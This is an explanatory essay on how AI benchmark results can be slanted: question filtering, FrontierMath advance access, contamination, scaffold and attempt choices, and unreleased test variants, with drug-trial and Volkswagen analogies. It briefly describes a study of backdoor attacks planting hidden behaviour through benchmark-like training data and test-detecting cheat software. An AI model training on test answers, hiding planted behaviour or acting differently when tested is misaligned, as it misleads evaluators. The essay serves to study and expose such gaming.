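Jain argues for the second explanation in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. Most public programming tests focus on fixing bugs, and Terminal-Bench includes puzzles such as finding the best move in a chess position, which few programmers ask an agent to do. Real requests are also shorter and vaguer than those in public tests. These are good reasons to build a new benchmark. Jain adds that CursorBench rankings match developers' experience better than public benchmarks do, but Cursor measured that experience too.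 Some outside results are also favourable. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and first on one of its harder tests.

It also came second on time and cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and a table of correct solutions omits both.

Cursor's way of collecting tasks could still unintentionally bias the test. Jain explains that the company starts from code its engineers kept and traces it back to the request that produced it. A request that no agent could handle produces no such code, so the method probably favours work that agents can already do. It may also favour work that suits Composer if the engineers often use that model, and Cursor said at the first launch that many of its staff were using it every day.

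Cursor has published a low score for its own model on a harder version of the test, though. On CursorBench 4.0, which added longer problems, Composer 2.5 scores 27.7% and ranks 73rd among the 81 combinations of model and setting that Cursor lists. Many of the models above it are newer, and the list omits Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether the new tasks changed the order of the three. Composer 2.5's score fell from 63.2% to 27.7% when Cursor changed the tasks, which makes either figure hard to interpret as a level of ability.

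### A rival in first place

Developers do not always build tests that their own models win. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval, its test of office work, on September 25, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 first. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude led on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives the win rates on plain text as 22% for GPT-5 and 14% for Claude, so a test with only plain-text tasks would have put OpenAI first.

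OpenAI chose the occupations by a published rule, which left it less room to pick favourable ones. It took the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each, it selected the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of their tasks involved no physical work. But OpenAI also chose the rule, and it explains the 60% threshold partly as a way to focus on occupations where AI could have the greatest effect on productivity.

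That choice hardly favours one AI company over another, but it can raise every model's score against the human professionals. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, specialised company software or communication with other people. Its instructions are unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to an average of 42% of their original length. Claude's first place is therefore good evidence that OpenAI didn't slant the ranking, but much weaker evidence that the models were close to professionals in ordinary office work.

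Eleven weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) singled out GDPval among the benchmarks on which the new model had set a record. Citing the 70.9% result, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 Thinking as its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level", though only on well-specified tasks. In September, the company had also said that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval results would improve, and they did. This doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 was trained in a similar way, but a test that is fair to competitors at first can become less fair once its owner starts developing models to do well on it.

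### Tests that current models fail

Some test-makers benefit from low scores. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers picked five models and kept only questions that all five failed. A hard test attracts attention, supports warnings about how little current models know or how fast they improve, and gives developers a reason to buy more expert-written data.

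Several companies that sell such data have an interest in difficult tests. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that good benchmarks need scarce experts, and it lists Esposito as chief economist of micro1, a company that supplies them. The leaderboard for *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of professional spreadsheet work, is on the website of Surge AI, another supplier. The best model passed 38.3% of attempts, and the paper concludes that the test "leaves wide headroom". The low score alone is not evidence of filtering, since the spreadsheets may simply be hard.

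Filtering out the questions that current models answer correctly necessarily lowers their scores. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and the current models solve 800 of them. The organisers publish only the other 200, on which the current models score zero. A new model then solves the same 800 questions and 40 of the remaining 200. It scores 20% on the published test, but on the full set the improvement is only from 80% to 84%. The filtering therefore exaggerates both the weakness of the old models and the progress made by the new one, which benefits whoever launches it.

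If the organisers say what share of the questions they discarded, readers can undo some of this:

score on all questions = share discarded + share kept × published score

Here that is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The formula assumes that the new model can still answer everything the organisers discarded.

Wohnig and colleagues also object that the filter treats models unequally. In their example, two models each solve half of all tasks, but the test contains only tasks that the first solves and the second fails. The first scores 100% and the second zero, although they are equally able. The five models used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam start at a disadvantage to any new model with different weaknesses, although the exam didn't select questions that a favoured model could solve.

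Part of the newcomer's gain can be luck. Language models often give different answers to the same question on different attempts. For example, a model might always fail 100 questions and get another 400 right a quarter of the time. After one attempt at each, the filter keeps the first 100 and about 300 of the others. If the same model takes the resulting 400-question test, it should get about 75 questions right and score 19%, without having improved.

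Test-makers have a sound reason to remove easy questions, since a question that every model answers correctly can't separate the models. Esposito and Zhang write a question's power to separate models as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is its difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models and z is how far developers have been able to prepare for it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability, so a question that every model fails is no more useful for ranking them than one that they all pass. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* likewise finds that tasks of middling difficulty preserve rankings best. Questions that every current model fails become more useful as later models begin to solve some of them.

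Filtering also concentrates mistakes. If the stored answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. Let e be the share of faulty questions before filtering and p the share of sound questions that the filter removes. If no model happens to give the wrong stored answer, the share of faulty questions afterwards is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p))

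With 5% of questions faulty at the start, the results are:

| Sound questions removed | Faulty questions in the final test | Best honest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 21% | 79% |
| 95% | 51% | 49% |

Filtering with better models leaves a larger share of mistakes among the remaining questions. In the last row, a system that answered every question correctly would score only 49%, and readers might conclude that it lacked half the knowledge in the test.

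Jain reports that OpenAI stopped publishing results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, partly because it found that nearly 60% of the unsolved problems had flawed tests. Nobody had filtered out the problems that current models could solve, but such a filter would have kept these unsolved ones. The error rate for Humanity's Last Exam may be different, because it depends on how carefully its reviewers checked the answers. Checking answers before filtering is not enough, because filtering can turn a low error rate into a high one. Organisers can find many of the mistakes by asking new experts to answer the remaining questions without seeing the stored answers.

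## Owning the test and seeing it in advance

A developer that sees a test before its competitors do can raise its score even if the choice of questions is fair. One way is contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in a model's training data. A developer that never trains on the questions can still benefit by using the test to choose between versions of its model or to learn what form the answers should take.

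### How advance access raises a score

A model that has trained on a question and its answer may simply recall the answer. If it has memorised a share m of the answers and can solve a share a of the other problems, then

expected score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that can solve 10% of the problems and has memorised one answer in six will score 25%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which may well include a public test and discussions of its answers.

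An early sign of this came from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a 2023 result in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. If the old and recent problems had been equally easy for the model, the chance of all ten successes falling on the old ones would have been about 1 in 185,000. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the recent problems could have been harder.

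Training on close variants of the test questions also raises scores. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained two small models in five ways on three kinds of task, and the benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations. In some of these, a language model wrote new examples based on the test questions, and a filter removed those most similar to the originals. The experiment was about attackers who plant hidden behaviour in training data, so it doesn't show how much real developers gain. A developer could end up with such variants by accident if it bought practice problems from someone who wrote them with the test in mind.

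A developer needs only the scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it trains 20 versions, each able to solve 30% of the problems in a field, and runs them all on a test of 290 problems. The standard error of each score is 2.7 points, and if the errors are independent, the highest score will average about 35%. On a test of 50 problems, it would average about 42%. Real versions of a model are similar, so their errors overlap and the gain is smaller. But a team has to choose between versions, so ordinary engineering may bias its reported score upward.

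Knowing a test's answer format in advance helps a developer when correct answers in the wrong format get no marks. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, requires each answer to be a short computer program that takes no input and prints no output. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the full instructions, so any developer can prepare for them. If only one developer knew them, its competitors would lose marks for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

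The usual check for these problems is a holdout set, made up of questions or answers that the test-maker keeps from everyone whose system it tests. It works better for some routes than for others:

| Route | What the developer needs | How it can happen by accident | Does a holdout set expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the questions | Questions, usually with answers | Web text contains them | Yes |
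| Training on close variants | Questions or a good description | Practice problems resemble the test | Partly, if the held-out questions resemble the variants too |
| Choosing between versions | Scores only | Ordinary development | Yes |
| Knowing the format | Instructions or sample questions | Ordinary preparation | No, because the format is the same |

### A developer that owned the test

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It had worked with more than 60 mathematicians on new, unpublished problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). A month later OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%.

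OpenAI had commissioned the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the company paid for 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test whenever it liked, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch to run it.

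The contract also required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and got it shortly before the o3 launch. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but didn't yet explain who owned the questions or who could see the answers. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that an AI company was paying for their work, although Epoch says the contract would have allowed it to tell them that much.

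Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that the matter escalated when an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that there was "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the materials to train models. When the article appeared, OpenAI had not answered a question about whether it had used its access to train o3.

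OpenAI's promise, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. The company could have kept that promise and still run the test during development to choose the version that scored best. Similarly, according to a comment in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a private test would be fine if Epoch applied it only to new releases, but a developer that can run it at will can use the scores to guide its work.

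For the holdout set, Epoch planned to give OpenAI the statements of 50 problems without the solutions. The Decoder quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that he believed OpenAI's reported score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on that set. When OpenAI announced the 25%, it had run the test itself on problems it owned, and nobody else could check the result.

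### Why o3 scored 25% and then about 10%

On April 18, 2025, Epoch published its own test of the o3 model that OpenAI had released. The model scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). At least three explanations don't involve misuse of the questions.

First, the models were different. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation also found the released o3 significantly worse than the December preview on its own reasoning tests. OpenAI didn't own those tests, so this is fairly good evidence that the model had changed.

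OpenAI may also have used more computing power, or better software around the model. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text per problem, because they were increasingly running into the old limit. That limit could evidently lower a model's score, though it may not have affected o3's much in April.

Finally, OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. That difference can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and the same model failed all 110 others, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%.

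Contamination doesn't explain the gap very well either. By Epoch's later count, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems, so a model that had memorised them should also have done well when Epoch ran the test. The exception would be if OpenAI had trained the preview on the answers and the released model without them. We can't rule that out from the two scores, or tell how much each of the other differences contributed. Finding out would have required running the December model in Epoch's set-up and comparing its results on open and held-out problems.

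### Results on problems that OpenAI couldn't see

Epoch later made that comparison for newer models. By then FrontierMath had four tiers. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4, added in July 2025, contains research-level problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, but not the solutions to 53 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions.

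The table combines those results with earlier ones from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The figures for GPT-5 Pro count any problem it solved in either of two runs.

| Model | Problems | Solved, with solutions open to OpenAI | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
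| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received, whereas memorised answers would have produced the opposite result. Epoch concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better on the problems with open solutions. Epoch found that neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap was statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems, the 95% range for the ten-point gap runs from about −5 to +25, so the result is compatible with either no advantage or a large one.

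The held-out Tier 4 problems may also have been easier, which could hide an advantage on the problems OpenAI could see. Testing a competitor's model on both groups would help settle this. Suppose OpenAI's model solved half of each group, while a competitor's model with no access to either solved 35% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the held-out ones. The problems OpenAI could see would then appear to be harder, and its equal scores would hide an advantage of about 15 points.

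A holdout set also becomes less secret each time someone uses it. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after its usual method ran into technical problems, which meant entering the held-out problems into OpenAI's own product. For data security, Epoch tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers, but that is possible only if the developer lets others host its model. The answers stay secret in both cases, although a developer that keeps the questions could work them out.

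### Errors, corrections and saturation

Because the problems were private, most mathematicians also couldn't check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version, released on June 12. Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, leaving 338.

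According to henry, OpenAI's own testing had found more errors than expected before Epoch began its review. In this case, the owner's access improved the test. But an owner has most reason to look for errors that lower its own model's score, so fixing only the errors it reports would tend to raise that score. Epoch's review was a better method because it used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic to find suspicious problems across the whole set, then had mathematicians examine them.

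Scores on Tier 4 rose quickly. The best was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% on the old version. On the corrected version, henry gives 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI itself published the last figure, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Astra also solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, and in September 2026 Epoch declared the tier saturated. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a test that Epoch ran on September 29.

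Anthropic's 90.2% is the best evidence that models could do well on these problems without privileged access, because only OpenAI had that access. But the score comes from a much later model than o3, so it can't show how OpenAI obtained 25% in 2024.

Even when a problem is kept secret, its answer may already be public. When GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI found that it had apparently used a 2011 preprint to avoid much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. Finding it was an achievement, but a different one from the mathematics the author meant to test.

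### Public tests leak and private tests need trust

Anyone can inspect a public test, and any developer can train on it. A private test is harder to train on, but readers have to trust its owner. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes how, if a new model's score doubled, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had begun to do research-level mathematics or had just solved more of the problems that were simpler than expected.

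Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is the definition of what the test should measure, along with the evidence that it does so.

Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American college admissions test, as their model. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because a pupil remembers little of an exam, whereas a company that runs its own model can record every question a tester sends. AI tests therefore need stricter secrecy than the SAT.

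Economic theory gives some support for hiding part of a test's content. In one model that Truong and colleagues describe, an employer announces two possible sets of weights for parts of a job and later picks one at random. Workers who dislike risk then spread their effort, because they can't tell which part will count most. This can work better than any fully open scheme if the workers also know more than the employer about their own strengths. By analogy, a developer that didn't know how a benchmark would weight coding and writing would have to improve both.

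FrontierMath shows a gap in the proposal. Its problems were private, and Epoch published sample problems and its method, yet the developer with the most to gain had the answers. A private test has to be kept from every company whose models it evaluates, including the company that funds it. Keeping it equally secret from all developers is still not enough if some get more chances to learn from it. Critics have made this complaint about Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers.

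Keeping questions private also makes it easier for a test-maker to slant the selection or overlook mistakes, because a published design doesn't show which questions it chose. Scale AI sells training data to developers and ranks their models on secret questions, so readers have particular reason to want an outside check. An independent reviewer could examine the questions in confidence, and the owner could publish each set after replacing it. Readers would then learn about a slant or an error eventually, though often after developers had used the scores to promote a launch.

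Epoch's newer test avoids part of this choice by asking questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 public problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026, so there was no answer key to own or leak. A model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. In the first tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the four other models solved none.

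A developer can still practise on the 68 problems, but it can't memorise a solution until somebody has found one. Epoch expects published solutions to end up in training data, and says it can then leave out any problem solved before a model's training ended. Each solution will make the test smaller for later models. The method also works only in fields where a computer can recognise a correct answer that no person has yet found.

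## Setting the conditions of the comparison

Even when the questions are fair and nobody has seen them, a test-maker can favour one model by giving it better tools, more attempts or more time than its competitor. Drug companies make similar choices when they set the doses of their own drug and a competitor's in trials, and psychiatrists were examining the consequences two decades ago.

### Drugs that won their makers' trials

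*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs directly with one another. Drug companies had at least partly funded 33 of them. In the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, the researchers replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and masked the doses. Two physicians who didn't know who had sponsored each trial then rated which drug each abstract favoured, and they agreed every time. The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 abstracts, and in 19 of the 21 that had passed peer review.

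According to Gulf News' *Are drug studies fudged?*, Eli Lilly's olanzapine beat Janssen's risperidone in all five of the comparisons that Lilly funded, but risperidone won three of the four that Janssen funded. A high success rate would not be suspicious if companies only tested their drugs against weaker ones, but that can't explain why trials of the same two drugs contradicted each other.

Heres and colleagues read the full reports to see how this could happen. Research from the mid-1990s had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day. Higher doses increased the risk of movement problems, such as stiffness and tremor, without working any better. Trials sponsored by risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg, but trials sponsored by its competitors consistently used higher doses, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Several trials set the olanzapine dose too low, capping it at 15 mg although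 20 mg was the most effective dose.

How quickly doctors raise a dose can also affect the comparison. Risperidone requires a gradual increase, whereas olanzapine does not. In a trial of a few weeks, a drug that starts slowly has less time to work at its full dose, but a faster increase may cause more side effects. This makes it hard to find a schedule that is fair to both drugs.

The choice of patients can favour a newer drug. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs entered trials against it, so some patients might already have tried it without success. Readers could seldom tell from the reports whether the trials excluded these patients. For example, two drugs might each help 60% of patients who have taken neither. If 30% of the patients in a trial have already failed to improve on the older drug, and only 10% of those would respond to it now, the older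 drug helps 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45% of the patients. If the newer drug still helps 60%, its result is 15 points higher even though the two drugs are equally good. In practice, the gap would probably be smaller, since patients who don't improve on one drug often do worse on others too.

Some sponsors also chose a generous standard for calling two drugs equally effective. In two trials, a drug could qualify with just over 60% of its competitor's effect.

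Heres and colleagues caution that there is "no proof" that any of these choices produced the results. The two authors who looked for bias knew who had sponsored each trial, and most of the problems they found were subtle. The sponsored trials also met high methodological standards in many respects. To measure the effect of a suspicious dose, someone would have to repeat the trial with a better dose. The 90% figure comes from abstracts, so it partly reflects which results the trial authors chose to emphasise.

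### The same drugs in an independent trial

A much larger trial, SINO, later compared seven antipsychotics without industry funding. *Efficacy and Tolerability of Seven Antipsychotic Drugs in Acutely Ill Patients* describes how Yue and colleagues randomly assigned 3,067 patients in 32 Chinese hospitals to six weeks on one of the drugs. Doctors could adjust the doses, and the people who assessed the symptoms didn't know which drug a patient was taking.

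Olanzapine and risperidone both reduced symptoms more than quetiapine, aripiprazole and ziprasidone did, by about 5.5 to 8 percentage points. Neither was significantly better than the two older drugs in the trial, haloperidol and perphenazine. The psychiatrist Oliver Freudenreich considers the differences small. In *Schizophrenia* (Freudenreich, 2026), he writes that the results largely confirm what doctors had already inferred from earlier trials.

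The side effects differed much more. Psychiatric News' *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?* reports movement problems in 9% of patients on olanzapine, against 26% to 55% on the five drugs other than olanzapine and quetiapine. But patients on olanzapine had the highest risk of weight gain. So in an accurate comparison of olanzapine and risperidone, Lilly could have won by measuring movement problems and Janssen by measuring weight.

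SINO gives a more credible ranking than a set of trials that mostly favoured their sponsors. It doesn't establish which of the earlier choices caused the contradictions, because Yue and colleagues didn't repeat any of those trials with corrected doses. SINO's patients were all Han Chinese and aged 18 to 45, so the ranking may differ somewhat in other groups.

### The software around a model

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and software that lets the model act. The scaffold determines, for example, whether the model can search a set of files, how much of its earlier work it can see and when it has to stop. A developer usually knows how to build a good scaffold for its own model, and has less reason to spend time on one for a competitor's.

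The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton, tests many models in the same scaffolds so that readers can compare them. One of its tests, CORE-Bench Hard, requires agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% in a general scaffold and 42% in one made for the test, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. When Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried the model in a scaffold that used Claude Code, the company's own programming tool, the score rose to 78%, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code*. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the organisers checked Carlini's results, corrected some grading errors and declared the benchmark solved less than two weeks after publishing the lower score.

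*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from other people's tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points just by moving to Claude Code. On a related test, Grok 4's scores in a public scaffold and in xAI's own differed by at least 13 points.

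The choice of scaffold affects some models' scores more than others'. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three openly available models, each in three scaffolds, on 642 corrected programming tasks. One model's scores varied by 0.9 points across scaffolds, another's by 1.7, and Inkling's by 7.5.

| Test | Model | Change of scaffold | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
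| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | Leaderboard's own to Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard to Claude Code | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent to xAI's own | 58.6% | 72–75% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | Pi to OpenCode | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | Pi to OpenCode | 96.0% | 97.7% |

The differences in the study by Dan and colleagues are small partly because the scores are high. A model that solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most four points from a better scaffold, so the same scaffolds might matter more on a harder test. The large differences in the first three rows may be unusual, because people tend to report a change of scaffold when it has a striking effect.

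A controlled experiment avoids some of that selection. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, announced the design in advance, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that required research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only about 6 points.

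Starace had expected scaffolds to matter less for more capable models. But on the harder questions, with the faulty runs excluded, the most capable of the three Claude models gained the most. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of its lower scores.

Random variation can look like a scaffold effect, especially in small tests. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved between 6 and 10 of the same 15 customer-service tasks, depending on the scaffold. But when the researchers repeated a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, its result rose from 11 to 13. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that scores on a much larger programming test varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on the run. A lead of two or three points from one run is therefore weak evidence,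 even when the conditions are identical.

### Unequal effort

Elicitation, or getting a model to show its best performance, can take weeks. Starace notes that METR, an independent evaluator, spent two to three weeks of engineering time adjusting scaffolds for two models in a study and less on the others. METR didn't sell any of those models, but a company that tests its own product against competitors has the same limited time and a financial reason to spend most of it on its own product. In safety tests, by contrast, a developer may gain from weak elicitation.

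*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much developers gain by setting their own test conditions. For Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, the developers' own scores on a programming test were 2–4% above the best results from open-source scaffolds. The survey attributes the gap to prompts, extra computing and ways of choosing between several candidate answers. It compares published scores, so it can't separate these causes as well as an experiment could.

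An outside tester may also put a model at a disadvantage by accident. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the Chinese company MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service test through the company's own programming interface than through the widely used standard one. A tester who ran every model through the standard interface would have underestimated MiniMax's model despite treating them all the same way.

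### Attempts, votes and time

A test-maker can also raise a score by giving a model several attempts at each question. If it has a probability p of solving a question in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Alternatively, the model can answer several times and submit its most common answer. This is majority voting. For five attempts, the chance that at least three are correct is

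10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Success in one attempt | At least one success in five | At least three in five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 32% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 80% | Nearly 100% | 94% |

Voting among a model's answers helps if the model is usually right and can hurt if it is usually wrong, although a correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ. A user can copy this method by paying for five answers. Counting a question as solved when any answer is correct is realistic only if the user can recognise the correct one, as a programmer with good automatic checks sometimes can.

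A comparison is unfair if only one model gets extra attempts at each question. In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 model beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the AIME mathematics contest. TechCrunch reported that the chart included Grok's result from voting among 64 answers but omitted the equivalent result for OpenAI's model. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high. One of xAI's founders replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with one another.

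Computing resources can affect a score even when every model gets one attempt. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the fewest resources. Time limits can matter too. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the limit. Of these, 65 still passed. If the other 13 had succeeded with more time, Gemini's score would have risen from 94.9% to about 96.9%, level with GPT-6 Astra's.

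Testers sometimes leave out questions as well. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 334 of the 477, it would score 70%. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed every missing problem and 71.4% if it solved them all, so the omission could raise its score by at most about three points. Such omissions are also common practice, and Epoch itself uses 484 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Readers can calculate these limits only if the tester publishes the number of missing questions.

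### When the tested product isn't the one on sale

In the most extreme case, the test measures something that customers never get. American regulators approved Volkswagen's diesel cars after they met the limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile in laboratory tests. When researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW stayed at or below the limit on most of the same routes, so ordinary driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagen results.

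In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency explained in a notice of violation why Volkswagen's cars polluted more on the road than in official tests. Their software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced their effectiveness on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

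When Meta launched its AI model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put the model in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation and had not released. When Chatbot Arena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected from developers, and they changed their rules.

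Unlike Volkswagen, Meta disclosed the difference in its launch material, and nobody accused it of building a model that could detect the test. Dozens of models also had similar scores on the site, so a fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality. But a developer who chose Meta's model because it ranked second would still have downloaded a different model from the one that earned that rank. *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* (Reiter) makes the more general complaint that the version large companies enter on Chatbot Arena may not be the one they offer the public. Meta had also tried 27 private variants there before the launch, which is a separate problem of selective reporting.

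### What standard conditions cost

The simplest remedy is to run every model in the same scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, does this with a plain scaffold in which the model can only type commands. No developer can then gain from building a better scaffold. But programmers who use Claude often do so through Claude Code, and a plain scaffold may underestimate the results they would get, as CORE-Bench did. A common scaffold can also suit one model better than another. Heres and colleagues raise a similar objection to fixed doses in drug trials, because doctors normally adjust the dose to the patient.

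For a claim about models, several scaffolds are better than one. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how far a ranking of models would hold up in other scaffolds. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the ranking can't exceed

M / (M + I/n)

where M is the variance between models, I is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four.

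In 22 real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold) had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84. Many leaderboards are therefore good evidence about which combination to buy but much weaker evidence about which model is best. Testing every model in several scaffolds would help, but it multiplies the cost.

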